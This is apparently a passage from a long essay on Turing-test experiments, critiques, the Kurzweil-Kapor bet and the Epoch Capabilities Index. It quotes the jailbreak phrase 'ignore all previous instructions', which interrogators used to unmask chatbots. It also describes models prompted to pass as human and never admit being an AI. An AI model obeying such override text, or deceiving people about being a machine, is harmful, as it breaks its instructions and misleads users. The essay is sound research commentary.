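Turing imagined an interrogator who sets chess problems and asks for sonnets. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games, asking about the witness's job or day, and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half of them. They asked outright whether the witness was human in 19% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%.

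The largest share of interrogators' reasons for choosing a witness, 27%, concerned style, such as a typo or a turn of phrase, and 23% concerned how smoothly the conversation went. Many interrogators said only that they could "just tell". The more accurate interrogators noticed how a witness handled questions, for instance that it always replied with a question of its own. Others correctly chose the witness who didn't know something that any AI would know.

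Interrogators were also unusually accurate when they tried a jailbreak, a message meant to override a model's instructions, such as "ignore all previous instructions". Jones and Bergen warn that the jailbreak may not explain the accuracy, since the people who thought of it may have been better interrogators anyway. They looked for other signs of a good interrogator, including age, knowledge of language models and frequent use of chatbots, but found none that held in both groups. The students did better than the Prolific workers, perhaps because they could ask a fellow student about campus slang and places to eat lunch. But they did better with almost every line of questioning, so they may just have been more careful.

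### A test of humanlikeness

Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test is now a test of humanlikeness and measures intelligence only indirectly. In 1950, the most obvious failing of machines was that they couldn't do what an intelligent person could. Now that machines are good at arithmetic, chess and general knowledge, an interrogator has more reason to suspect that the witness who can answer everything is the machine.

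The win rates support this reading. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, even though it can write programs and translate between languages and ELIZA can't. Some interrogators chose ELIZA because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. When Jones and Bergen changed GPT-4.5's prompt, its win rate doubled from 36% to 73%, a larger change than any sound measure of general ability would show for a model whose knowledge and reasoning ability stayed the same.

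Restrepo Echavarria (2025), in *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, came to a similar view after an experiment in which ChatGPT-4 failed the test. His interrogators said they recognised it because its intellectual abilities exceeded those of an individual person.

A witness wins by matching the interrogator's idea of a person or by differing from the interrogator's idea of an AI, and both ideas change over time. If people learn that chatbots can use slang, a model's win rate may fall even though the model hasn't changed. This makes win rates from different years hard to compare, which is a serious drawback when the test is used to settle a decade-long bet.

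A pass is still some evidence of ability, because the machine has to follow what the interrogator says, stay consistent and answer questions nobody prepared it for. The programs that entered the Loebner contests did this badly. The review *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* says the results can be taken to show that machines have passed the test as Turing first conceived it, but treats the test as only one of many pieces of evidence about chatbots' intelligence.

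### Whether the persona spoils the pass

The models passed reliably only when researchers told them what sort of person to be, so the researchers may deserve some of the credit. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) made this complaint in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* about earlier two-party tests, whose designers had given the models backstories, slang and deliberate delays. They thought such tests measured deception strategies instead of the model's own ability to converse like a person. The persona also resembles PARRY's finesse, because a shy young person who types in slang has an excuse for short, vague answers.

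Jones and Bergen reply that every program, including ELIZA, depends on instructions that somebody wrote. A language model with no prompt would fail simply because it would say it was an AI. A developer could also train the persona into the model so that it needed no prompt, and it would be odd if this turned a fail into a pass. They also argue that simple tricks can't explain a win, since the machine has to seem more human than a real person in the same game. This last argument is weaker than the others, because if interrogators choose by style, a trick of style can beat a real person who happens to write formally.

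They accept that the failures with the plain prompt are significant. The models had the goal and the rules but couldn't identify which behaviour would look human.

In a later experiment in Finland, reported in *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) described their planned Turing test to a language model and asked it to write the prompt. It produced instructions to play a Finn aged 18 to 35, write incomplete sentences, forget details and avoid seeming too analytical. ChatGPT 5.2 followed this prompt in 36 three-party games in Finnish, lasting 30 to 100 minutes. In each game, a participant typed at least three questions, saw the answers of a person and the model side by side, and then tried to identify the human. Seventeen participants were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided.

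Segersven and Henttonen predicted before the experiment that participants would beat chance, because models train on far less Finnish than English and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written language. But the participants underestimated the model. In 23 judgments, they gave colloquial language as their reason for thinking a witness was human. Only two were correct, and 15 were wrong. In earlier games where people imitated members of another social group, language had been the most reliable clue.

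The Finnish result has two weaknesses. The researchers added an instruction to match the length of the human's answer, which removed a clue that might have exposed the model. And 36 games are too few to rule out that participants could identify the human about two thirds of the time.

Even so, it answers much of the complaint about the persona. A model that can write its own persona has worked out what Jones and Bergen had to tell theirs, though somebody still had to ask it to write one. The persona doesn't invalidate a pass if the question is whether a system set up to fool people can do so. It matters more if a pass is supposed to show general ability, because a general system should need only the goal. The plain-prompt figures are fairer for that purpose.

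### Whether a machine can win too often

A perfect copy of a person would win half its games. Rahimov and colleagues therefore argue that no machine should "outperform" humans in a Turing test, and that a win rate above 50% shows that the experimenters ran the test incorrectly. On a strict reading of "indistinguishable", GPT-4.5 failed. Interrogators picked it as the human in 73% of its games, so they must have noticed some difference between it and the people. Reversing all their verdicts would have correctly identified the human in those same games.

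Jones and Bergen answer that people differ in how human they seem. If two real people competed, the livelier one might win most of the games, but nobody would conclude that the other was not human. A machine can be better than most people at seeming human, just as it can be better at writing poems. They add that the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

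Careless interrogators can't explain GPT-4.5's 73% win rate. An interrogator who guesses picks the machine as the human half the time, so guessing pulls every win rate towards 50%. If many interrogators guessed, GPT-4.5 must have fooled the attentive ones in more than 73% of their games. For example, suppose that 46% of the interrogators guessed and the rest always recognised ELIZA, which would give ELIZA the 23% win rate it had. With the same interrogators, GPT-4.5 would have to fool the attentive ones in about 93% of their games to win 73% overall.

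Careless human witnesses are a better explanation. A student who takes part for course credit and answers "idk" to everything makes any machine seem more human by comparison, and Jones and Bergen offered no reward for being recognised as human. Rahimov and colleagues also question the procedure because the same people switched between interrogator and witness and received the instructions for both roles together. They add that accuracy fell as people played more games, when practice should have improved it. But Jones and Bergen gave players no feedback between rounds, so players had little to learn from, and the number of games had a significant effect only among the Prolific workers.

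Software has detected real differences that the players missed. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software could identify the conversation between two humans in each of 557 pairs from the five-minute games. GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text, was right 89% of the time when it read only the witnesses' messages. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 78% of the time and GPT-5.5 76%, while the original interrogators were right in 55% of the same games. The two language models may have had an advantage, since they are newer than the AI witnesses and could have seen similar text in training.

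The persona misled these models too. When the witness had a persona, Opus's accuracy fell from 96% to 59% and the human interrogators' from 69% to 40%. GPTZero, which looks for statistical patterns in the choice of words, was about as accurate as before, but it recognised ELIZA only 59% of the time, while Opus and GPT-5.5 always did. Whether a machine is indistinguishable from people therefore depends on the kind of judge. A win rate well above 50% shows that the interrogators had a wrong idea of what machines and people sound like, but it doesn't prove that the test was badly run.

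### Experiments that caught the machine

Rahimov and colleagues designed a stricter test to see whether better conditions would help the interrogators. They first ran a simple version, in which people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, chatted for two minutes with a single witness, which was always a machine. In the stricter version, the interrogator talked to a machine and a person at the same time for five minutes. The interrogator and the human witness worked together, and both earned double their $0.50 pay if the interrogator identified both witnesses correctly. Each participant had instructions for only one role, and a short quiz removed people who hadn't read them.

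Meta's Llama 3.2 1B played the machine throughout, sometimes prompted to make typos, hesitate and never admit to being an AI. These are the shares of interrogators who answered correctly.

| Prompt | Simple test | Stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% (28 of 41) | 93% (27 of 29) |
| Human-like | 44% (18 of 41) | 71% (22 of 31) |

In the stricter test, the model's win rate was 7% without the human-like prompt and 29% with it. The interrogators kept the rates this low with fairly ordinary questions, since the most common subject in the games with the prompt was the weather.

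Two other three-party experiments produced even higher detection rates, according to Rahimov and colleagues. Temtsin and colleagues (2025) set no time limit, and their interrogators identified GPT-4 Turbo as the machine 97% of the time. Restrepo Echavarria ran ten games of about seven minutes over WhatsApp, and the interrogators identified ChatGPT-4 in nine of them. Interrogators who were guessing would get nine or more right only about 1% of the time, so these interrogators probably could tell ChatGPT-4 from a human. But with only ten games, the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as about 56%. Giunti (2025), in *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, disputes Restrepo Echavarria's conclusion that ChatGPT-4 fails the Turing test, objecting that it relies on rigid criteria and limited data. He also argues that two-party and three-party tests are equally valid.

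### Older models or stricter tests

The experiments differ in their models as well as their rules, so comparing them doesn't establish that language models pass easy tests and fail hard ones. Rahimov and colleagues isolated the effect of the rules by keeping the same model. Their stricter test raised detection by 25 percentage points without the human-like prompt and by 27 with it. They changed several things at once, so their figures don't separate the effects of the second chat window, the extra time, the money and the quiz.

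Their model was also much smaller. Llama 3.2 1B has about one billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, while the Llama in Jones and Bergen's games has 405 billion. The 71% detection rate shows that the stricter test can expose a weak model, but Jones and Bergen's interrogators also caught a weak program, ELIZA, in 77% of games.

In Jones and Bergen's games, with the same interrogators and the same plain prompt, GPT-4o won 21% of the time and the later GPT-4.5 won 36%. Older models therefore probably explain some of the high detection rates in the experiments of Temtsin and colleagues and Restrepo Echavarria. The three-party format probably contributed too, because people had judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time when they had no human to compare it with. The prompt matters about as much as the model or the format. The human-like prompt lowered detection by more than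 20 points in both of Rahimov and colleagues' tests, and the persona raised GPT-4.5's win rate by 37 points.

Safety training can also make a machine easier to identify. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026), in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, included a live three-party game in a much larger project. Their interrogators identified GPT-3.5 every time, partly because it answered some questions by saying that it was an AI program and couldn't discuss the subject. Such refusals identify a machine very reliably but don't show how capable it is. The length and timing of GPT-3.5's replies also helped interrogators identify it. When Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a version of Llama 3 without safeguards, the interrogators began to make mistakes, though fewer in longer conversations.

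The evidence is mixed on whether expert interrogators do better than ordinary ones. Jones and Bergen found no benefit from knowing about language models. Zhang and colleagues asked 33 AI experts to judge written answers. The experts were better than other people at recognising the machine's answers, but no better at recognising a person's.

A properly adversarial test would combine a leading model in a good persona with expert interrogators paid for correctly identifying the machine and human witnesses paid for helping them. None of these experiments did this. Jones and Bergen's results show that leading models can pass when the interrogators are ordinary people who are mostly chatting. Neither those results nor the low win rates of older and smaller models show whether leading models would pass an adversarial test.

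### Machines that speak

A machine that passes the Turing test in text may still fail it in speech. For *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded people in a studio talking to nine speech systems, including versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They mixed these recordings, most under a minute long, with conversations between people, and 397 listeners made 2,968 judgments about whether the second speaker was human. Listeners judged the speech systems to be human 7% to 31% of the time, compared with 87% for people speaking English and 70% for people speaking Chinese.

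Li and colleagues had removed recordings in which a system said it was a machine and had evened out the pauses between speakers. The listeners also couldn't ask questions. This should have helped the machines, but listeners could still tell them from people by their voices. When annotators rated the recordings on 18 qualities, the systems came close to people in logic and in remembering what had been said. They did worse in rhythm, stress and emotion, and they rarely said "um" or took an audible breath.

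These systems date from 2025, and newer ones may sound more natural. The result matters for general AI mainly because it separates humanlikeness from intelligence, which people easily confuse. A flat voice makes a machine easy to recognise but hardly affects whether it could do an office job. Winning Loebner's gold medal, which required speech and vision, would have taken much more humanlikeness than passing a typed test, but not necessarily much more intelligence.

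### Six tasks instead of one conversation

If a conversation tests only part of human ability, one remedy is to have machines imitate people at many different things. Zhang and colleagues did this on a large scale, in work that appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October 2026. They collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks. Three of them mainly used language: writing a caption for a picture, saying which word another word brings to mind, and holding a conversation. The other three mainly used vision: naming a picture's dominant colour, listing three things in the picture, and moving one's eyes over it. (For the last task, an AI system predicts where a person would look.)

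In 72,191 tests, 1,916 people then judged whether answers came from a human or a machine. Apart from the live games, they couldn't question anyone and saw only a single answer or a finished conversation. Zhang and colleagues summarise the results with a score for how detectable the machines were,

D = ½ [p(H|H) + p(M|M)],

where p(H|H) is the share of human answers that judges called human, and p(M|M) is the share of machine answers that they called machine-made. Perfect judges would give a D of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. For captions, judges recognised 67% of the human answers and 46% of the machine answers, so D was about 0.57. It was also 0.57 for conversations, and 0.53 for word associations.

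Most of the 37 systems were built for particular tasks, and six systems that each imitate people at one task don't amount to a general system. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested GPT-4o on all six tasks, without training it for any of them. It scored between 0.44 and 0.56, so judges could barely tell its answers from a person's on any task. This comes closer to testing generality than a chat does, because one system has to handle pictures as well as words and can't pass by changing the subject.

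However, it doesn't come very close. An ordinary adult can do most of these tasks in seconds, and none of them requires learning a new skill or carrying out a long plan. A program like Crammer could prepare for all six tasks and still be unable to learn the card game.

The judges were also poor at some of the tasks. When Zhang and colleagues showed them identical eye movements laid over different pictures, the judges did no better than guessing. They did catch crude fakes, such as a gaze fixed on one random point, 82% of the time. A score near 0.5 on the eye-movement task may show only that people can't read eye movements. Simple classifiers, programs trained on labelled examples, recognised about 80% of both the human and the machine eye movements, so the two did differ.

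A Turing test with more tasks still measures how well a machine imitates people, not whether it is right. If most people mistake a half-hidden dog for a wolf, a machine that also says "wolf" imitates them well but is wrong. The captioning system GIT scored higher than another, BLIP, on a standard measure of caption quality, but BLIP was better at passing for human. Zhang and colleagues say they did not set out to measure intelligence.

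Rahimov and colleagues propose more and harder tasks. In their "Ultimate Turing Test", the witnesses would interpret videos, understand sarcasm in speech, and write and debug software, and the human witness could be an expert such as a software engineer. A machine would need real skill to keep up with that engineer. But if it finished a day's programming in two minutes, the interrogator would recognise it at once, so to pass it would have to work slowly and add some mistakes. The testers could avoid this by ignoring speed and style and asking only whether the machine's software was as good as the engineer's. The test would then be a benchmark with a human baseline, since the machine would no longer need to imitate anyone.

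## The Kurzweil-Kapor bet and other long Turing tests

In 2002, programs at the Loebner contest still relied on evasion. That year, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor staked $20,000 on whether a computer would pass a much harder Turing test by the end of 2029 (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*). Kapor predicted that none would. It was to be the first wager on Long Bets, a site run by the Long Now Foundation. The money goes to charity, either to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins or to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

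### Twenty-four hours of interviews

Kurzweil prepared the rules in consultation with Kapor and published them as *A wager on the Turing test* (2002). A committee of three runs the test. Each man fills one seat, and those two members choose the third. The committee then picks three judges and three human witnesses whom the judges don't know. In each trial, every judge exchanges typed messages with each of the four witnesses (the computer and the three people) for two hours, for a total of 24 hours. All four witnesses try to seem human and may invent their life stories.

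The computer has to succeed in two votes. In the first, each judge decides whether each witness is a human or a machine, and the computer must fool at least two of the three judges. In the second, each judge ranks the witnesses from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer's median rank must equal or exceed the median ranks of at least two of the three human witnesses.

In the two invented trials below, each judge calls only the lowest-ranked witness a machine. The ranks are listed in order from the first judge to the third.

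| Witness | Trial A ranks | Trial A median | Trial B ranks | Trial B median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 3, 2, 3 | 3 | 2, 1, 2 | 2 |
| Ann | 4, 3, 4 | 4 | 4, 3, 3 | 3 |
| Ben | 2, 1, 1 | 1 | 3, 4, 1 | 3 |
| Carl | 1, 4, 2 | 2 | 1, 2, 4 | 2 |

The computer passes Trial A because all three judges call it human and its median of 3 beats Ben's and Carl's. In Trial B it wins the first vote because the first and third judges mistake a real person for the machine. But it fails the trial, since its median of 2 matches only Carl's.

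The second vote is hard even for a perfect imitator. Suppose the judges can't tell the computer from the people at all, so that they rank the witnesses at random. The computer's median is then 3 or 4 in half of all trials, which is always enough to pass. It also passes in a few of the trials where its median is 2, and its total chance is

(32 + 4)/64 = 36/64,

or about 56%. A session consists of at least three trials, but Kurzweil didn't specify how many of them the computer has to pass. If one out of three is enough, the perfect imitator's chance rises to about 92%. If it needs two, its chance is 59%, and if it needs all three, 18%. The committee would be wise to settle this before anyone sees the votes.

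### Why each man expected to win

Kapor thought that no machine would keep up with a conversation that ranged widely enough over human life. He could imagine a computer getting a perfect score on the SAT, the American college admission test, because the test relies on recalling facts. But people also learn through their bodies, senses and emotions, and much of this knowledge is tacit, or never written down. Kapor argued that a machine that learned from scanned books would never acquire it, and that a clever judge could expose the gap. He also pointed to the field's history of excessive optimism. In the 1980s investors put large sums into expert systems, programs meant to match human specialists, but these worked only in narrow, rigid subjects.

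Kurzweil agreed that the test was broad, and for that reason he thought no set of tricks could pass it. He expected computers to catch up with the brain, whose capacity he estimated from 100 billion neurons, 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 operations per connection each second:

10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second.

Kurzweil predicted that ordinary silicon chips would reach this figure before 2020. The software would come from reverse-engineering the brain, partly with scanners the size of blood cells that travel through the capillaries. The machine would then read all of human literature. He considered responding to emotion the most complex thing people do, but he thought engineers could reproduce it like any other capability of the brain.

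Neither argument has held up entirely. Kurzweil was right that a machine could learn a great deal by reading, but wrong about how it would be built, since nobody made today's language models by copying the brain region by region. The models' success at learning from text is also a problem for Kapor's argument. Questions about human experience were among the least effective in Jones and Bergen's games, so people must have written enough about having a body to get a machine through five minutes of conversation. But Kapor had in mind "a smart judge bent on exposing it", and most of Jones and Bergen's interrogators made small talk.

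### Long, informed and adversarial

Matthew Barnett, a forecaster who follows AI, wrote the Metaculus question *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), which sets stricter conditions on the judges.

A "long" test lasts at least two consecutive hours. In that time, a program that relies on prepared answers will probably run out of them, and one with an invented biography has to stay consistent when the judge returns to a detail from the first ten minutes. Barnett requires only that the AI communicate "with judges" for two hours, so twelve judges could share one session and get ten minutes each. Kurzweil's rules avoid this loophole by giving every judge two hours with every witness.

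An "informed" test uses judges and human witnesses who all have an expert-level understanding of current AI and how it fails. Such judges are less likely to accept a persona that excuses the machine's mistakes, and the witnesses can deliberately do things that machines do badly. Knowledge of language models didn't help the interrogators in the five-minute games, but that knowledge was self-rated in the exit survey that Hager and colleagues describe, and the interrogators didn't have to be experts.

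In an "adversarial" test, the judges do their best to identify the machine, and the human witnesses do their best to show that they are human. A test doesn't qualify if it bans trickery, as the Loebner contest did, or if a witness is a bored student who answers "idk" to everything. Kurzweil tells the human witnesses to respond in as human a way as possible, but he leaves the choice of judges to the committee's "best judgment", so the judges might not be experts.

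Barnett's pass mark is more lenient than his conditions suggest. At least half the judges must rate the AI as more human than at least 20% of the human witnesses. With five human witnesses, the AI only has to avoid last place with half the judges. A machine that 45% of the expert judges ranked last would pass, although it would be fairly easy to recognise, since judges who were guessing would rank it last only one time in six. A perfect imitator would pass about 93% of the time even with only three judges, compared with 56% in one of Kurzweil's trials.

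### Forecasts of a test that nobody seems to have run

At the end of October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning, on the question Barnett (2020) posed in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. Traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, were much less confident. The chance on Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* was 52% that November and 54% by 10 June 2026, with 985 traders.

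In February 2025, Metaculus showed a forecast of 7 February 2029 for Barnett's long, informed, adversarial test. By October 2025, the median forecast had slipped three months to 10 May 2029. GPT-4.5's 73% win rate became public between those readings, but it evidently didn't persuade the forecasters that AI would soon fool experts given two hours.

These forecasts depend on both what machines can do and whether anyone holds the test. Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* counts only the Long Now Foundation's verdict. Kurzweil's rules provide for a final session in 2029, but nobody has to run Barnett's test. That may partly explain why Metaculus forecasters were more confident about the bet.

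By early December 2026, no one seems to have reported a test that meets either man's conditions. The Finnish games came closest in length, at 30 to 100 minutes, but Segersven and Henttonen recruited their 66 participants from a university database. Each participant was also judge and witness at the same time, switching between roles on one screen. In a much shorter game, more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with a person or a language model. According to *Who are you?* (2026), they identified their partner correctly 68% of the time overall, but only 60% of the time when the partner was a machine. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) describes this game as a measure of whether a machine can deceive people over a short period.

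When Eugene Goostman "passed" a short Turing test in 2014, Kurzweil rejected the claim, although he stood to gain from a generous reading of the bet. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he found the program lacking and posted a transcript of its answers. He expected a long period of dubious claims that programs had passed.

### A conversation as an exam

The main argument for a long test is that a skilled judge can use it to test almost anything. The judge might explain the rules of a new card game and play a few rounds, ask the system to find the mistake in a page of accounts, and then discuss a novel. An hour later, the judge can change one rule of the game and ask how the best opening move changes. Developers can't train a system on the questions because they aren't available beforehand. Manifold's *AGI When?* quotes Metaculus's view that a high-quality test would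 be extremely hard for an AI without broad knowledge, common sense and the ability to reason at least as well as people do.

A longer test is harder to pass because the judge has more chances to expose the machine. At the pace of Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games, two hours would allow about 175 messages. Suppose that half of them are questions, and that each question has a 2% chance of exposing the machine. The judge would have an 8% chance of exposing it with four questions, about as many as in a five-minute game, and an 83% chance with 88. This assumes that the judge keeps finding new things to ask, since two hours of questions about a single topic, such as the weather, would reveal little more than five minutes of them.

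The same Metaculus list of abilities includes "a high level of skill at deception", which is an odd requirement for general AI. Developers usually train their models to be honest about being machines, and one trader on Manifold thinks Kurzweil should lose on a literal reading of the bet because nobody will train an AI to lie as much as the test requires. An able system may also give itself away by knowing too much, so *Learning to Play* (2026) objects that the test discourages highly intelligent behaviour. Experts with two hours are the most likely to notice either problem, so longer tests make these false failures more common.

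In *There will always be a Voigt-Kampff test*, Sempere (2023) writes that there will probably still be ways to identify AI systems as they become more capable. The title refers to the procedure for detecting androids in the film *Blade Runner*. His examples for image models include hidden watermarks and a bias towards particular kinds of prettiness, neither of which would stop a system from doing useful work. A commenter on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a forecasting group's predictions, concludes that AI could transform the economy long before it passes an adversarial Turing test. The commenter adds that a machine could also pass the test and have little economic effect, for instance because it costs more than human workers.

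The trader on Manifold reasonably argues that the test demands more than intelligence so that a pass leaves no doubt. This makes it a poor way to find out early that general AI has arrived, but it suits Kapor, who bet that a machine couldn't impersonate a person and didn't claim that it couldn't be intelligent.

A more practical objection is that three of Kurzweil's trials take 72 hours of interviews and produce only nine verdicts on the computer. Jones and Bergen's interrogators spent roughly the same total time on 1,023 five-minute games. Anyone who asks for a session before the final one also has to pay for it, and the foundation needn't hold more than two of these early sessions. A sensible compromise would be to keep the two-hour interviews but use thirty judges, each of whom questions one person and one machine. That would take 120 hours and give a much more reliable win rate.

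The bet also restricts everyone to text messages as people understood them in 2001. A judge can ask a witness how to read an X-ray but can't send an X-ray for the witness to read. Metaculus's stronger question on general AI, which Longterm Wiki quotes, has a two-hour test that allows images and audio, but two hours is still too short to show whether a machine can learn a job over a week.

### Days of work and a million dollars

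In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" that measures how well an AI does a job over several days. The candidate, either an AI or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a web browser and Zoom. A judge designs a work task that the candidate doesn't know about in advance. For example, the candidate might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, with feedback along the way. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

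Ng keeps the judge's freedom to choose the questions, which he considers the best feature of Turing's test. He thinks developers tune their models, at least indirectly, to any fixed set of questions. He drops the requirement to imitate a human because the Loebner contest rewarded programs for faking typing errors, while the main aim of AI development is useful work. An AI that answers calls politely and correctly can therefore pass his test even if every caller knows it is a machine.

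Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a "Modern Turing Test" in 2023. To pass, an AI has to turn $100,000 into $1 million within a few months by selling things online, according to Analytics India Magazine. The AI has to devise a product, write a business plan, find manufacturers and put the item on sale (Fortune, 2023). Information Age's *A new Turing Test should see if AI can make money* quotes a column in which Suleyman says he wants to know whether a machine can make "a meaningful impact in the world", not whether it is intelligent "as such".

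The Decoder's *Deepmind founder proposes a new kind of Turing test* reports that he expected AI to be creating and selling products on its own within two years. In October 2025, after those two years had passed, Metaculus forecasters gave AI a 13% chance of passing the full million-dollar test before 2030.

Profit is easy to verify but a poor measure of general ability. Hackaday points out that most people would fail, so a system with the abilities of an ordinary adult probably would too. Luck could also produce a false pass. A company that runs 100 copies of a mediocre program, each with a 1% chance of success, has a 63% chance of at least one success. The copies would need $10 million in total, a small sum for a large company that wants to announce general AI.

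Neither proposal is a Turing test in the usual sense, because nobody tries to tell the machine from a person. Suleyman keeps only the idea of judging a machine by what it does. Ng's version is closer, since a judge chooses the tasks and can compare the machine with a human, but it works like a benchmark with new tasks each time. It also needs many more details before it could settle a bet. Ng doesn't specify how many judges or jobs are required, and an AI that passes as a call-centre operator may have been trained only for that job.

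## The Epoch Capabilities Index: many benchmarks on one scale

If a judge invents new work for every candidate, as Ng suggests, it is hard to tell whether this year's system is better than last year's. Fixed tests make that comparison easy if every system takes the same ones. The first broad suites for language models used fixed tests and mostly reported averages. MMLU, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020, has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. BIG-bench (2022) has more than 200 tasks from hundreds of contributors, including finding checkmate in one move and guessing a film from a row of emoji. HELM, a Stanford project from the same year, gave 30 models the same tests and measured qualities such as bias and speed as well as accuracy.

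These suites no longer separate the leading models well. GPT-3 answered 44% of MMLU's questions correctly in 2020 and GPT-4 answered 86% in 2023, after which the best models all scored close together near the top. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Developers then move on to harder tests, so old and new models have few results in common. HELM's team had found the same problem among models from a single period. Before the project, the average model had results on only 18% of HELM's core tests, and some prominent models had none in common.

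Averaging scores doesn't make models comparable when they took different tests. If one model averages 80% on five easy tests and another averages 40% on five hard ones, we can't tell from the averages which is better. A single test can't cover the whole range of ability either. Ho, Denain and colleagues point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that OpenAI's first two GPT models would both score 0% on the very hard problems in FrontierMath, even though the second was substantially more capable.

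### Whether any list of tasks is general

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) raised a more basic objection in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. The title comes from a Sesame Street picture book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world. After seeing several rooms of assorted objects, he wonders where the rest is and finds a door labelled "Everything Else", which leads outside. Raji and colleagues argue that a benchmark of general ability has the same flaw, because any finite set of tasks is a selection that particular people made for particular reasons. A score shows only how well a system does on that selection.

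No list can contain every mental task, but a sample can still provide evidence about the whole. A pollster can estimate what a country thinks by asking a thousand people whose names are drawn at random from a register. There is no such register of mental tasks. Test designers choose tasks that they know about and can mark, so a larger list may just be a larger sample of the same kind of task.

Many of the individual tests have faults. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in 2025 and found that almost half of the designers' definitions of the ability they were testing covered a contested concept. Only 16% of the benchmarks came with statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty for comparing models. A composite score can average out random errors in individual benchmarks, but it can't correct a fault that most of them share.

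### A curve for every benchmark

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI launched in 2025, addresses the problem of missing results. Epoch AI computes it from 41 benchmarks, using the method that Ho and colleagues developed with funding from Google DeepMind. The method gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. It then predicts the model's score on the benchmark:

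expected score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The logistic curve σ is S-shaped. It stays near 0% for models whose capability is far below the benchmark's difficulty, rises through 50% where capability equals difficulty, and levels off near 100%. For a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, the formula gives these scores.

| Capability | α(C − D) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
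| 110 | −3 | 5% |
| 130 | −1 | 27% |
| 140 | 0 | 50% |
| 150 | 1 | 73% |
| 170 | 3 | 95% |
| 190 | 5 | 99% |

The formula reflects saturation. Raising a model's capability from 130 to 150 adds 46 percentage points to its score, but raising it from 170 to 190 adds only four. Near the middle of the curve, one extra percentage point corresponds to about 0.4 more points of capability. Going from 98% to 99% corresponds to seven, so a few badly written questions could make one model look far more capable than another.

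The slope depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, models go from failing nearly all of them to passing nearly all of them within a narrow range of capability. With a slope of 0.3 instead of 0.1, the model at 130 would score 5% and the model at 150 would score 95%. A benchmark like that separates models very well for a short time, until they all pass nearly every task.

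The formula comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare people who answered different questions. In an exam, C is a candidate's ability, D is the difficulty of one question, and the formula gives the probability that the candidate answers it correctly. Some computerised exams choose a harder question after each right answer and an easier one after each wrong answer. Two candidates may then both answer half their questions correctly, but the one who faced harder questions gets the higher mark.

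Ho and colleagues apply the theory to whole benchmarks because developers often publish only total scores. MMLU's 16,000 questions therefore count as a single result. Splitting MMLU into two halves and entering both would double its influence on the index without adding any new information. The basic formula also doesn't account for guessing, which earns about 25% on a test with four options per question, or for errors in the answer key, which can keep even a perfect model below 100%.

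### How shared results join the tests

Suppose two benchmarks, Easy and Hard, both have a slope of 0.1. An old model was tested only on Easy and scored 50%. A new model was tested only on Hard and also scored 50%. A third model was tested on both and scored 73% on Easy and 27% on Hard. According to the table above, the third model's capability is 10 points above Easy's difficulty and 10 points below Hard's, so Hard is 20 points harder than Easy. Since the old model's capability equals Easy's difficulty and the new model's equals Hard's, the new model is 20 points more capable than the old one, even though they were never tested on the same benchmark. The formula also predicts that the new model would score 88% on Easy and the old one 12% on Hard.

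In reality the slopes are unknown too, so one model in common isn't enough. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They adjusted the 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes together until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. They left out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

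The method needs no new tests, but it fills every gap by assuming that a model is equally capable at everything. A model that has taken only four coding tests gets a general capability score based on its coding. Crammer, the machine from the ten exams that had memorised every past paper, could score very well if its developer published only its four best results. Epoch AI limits such cherry-picking by running some tests itself and collecting other results from independent leaderboards. It still warns that the index may overrate models whose developers targeted particular benchmarks, and sees some evidence that this is more common among models with downloadable weights.

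The difficulty of the newest benchmarks is also hard to estimate. Few models do well on them at first, so nearly all the results lie on the flat bottom of the curve, where a benchmark of difficulty 190 produces much the same scores as one of difficulty 210. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates how hard these tests are.

### Fixing the scale

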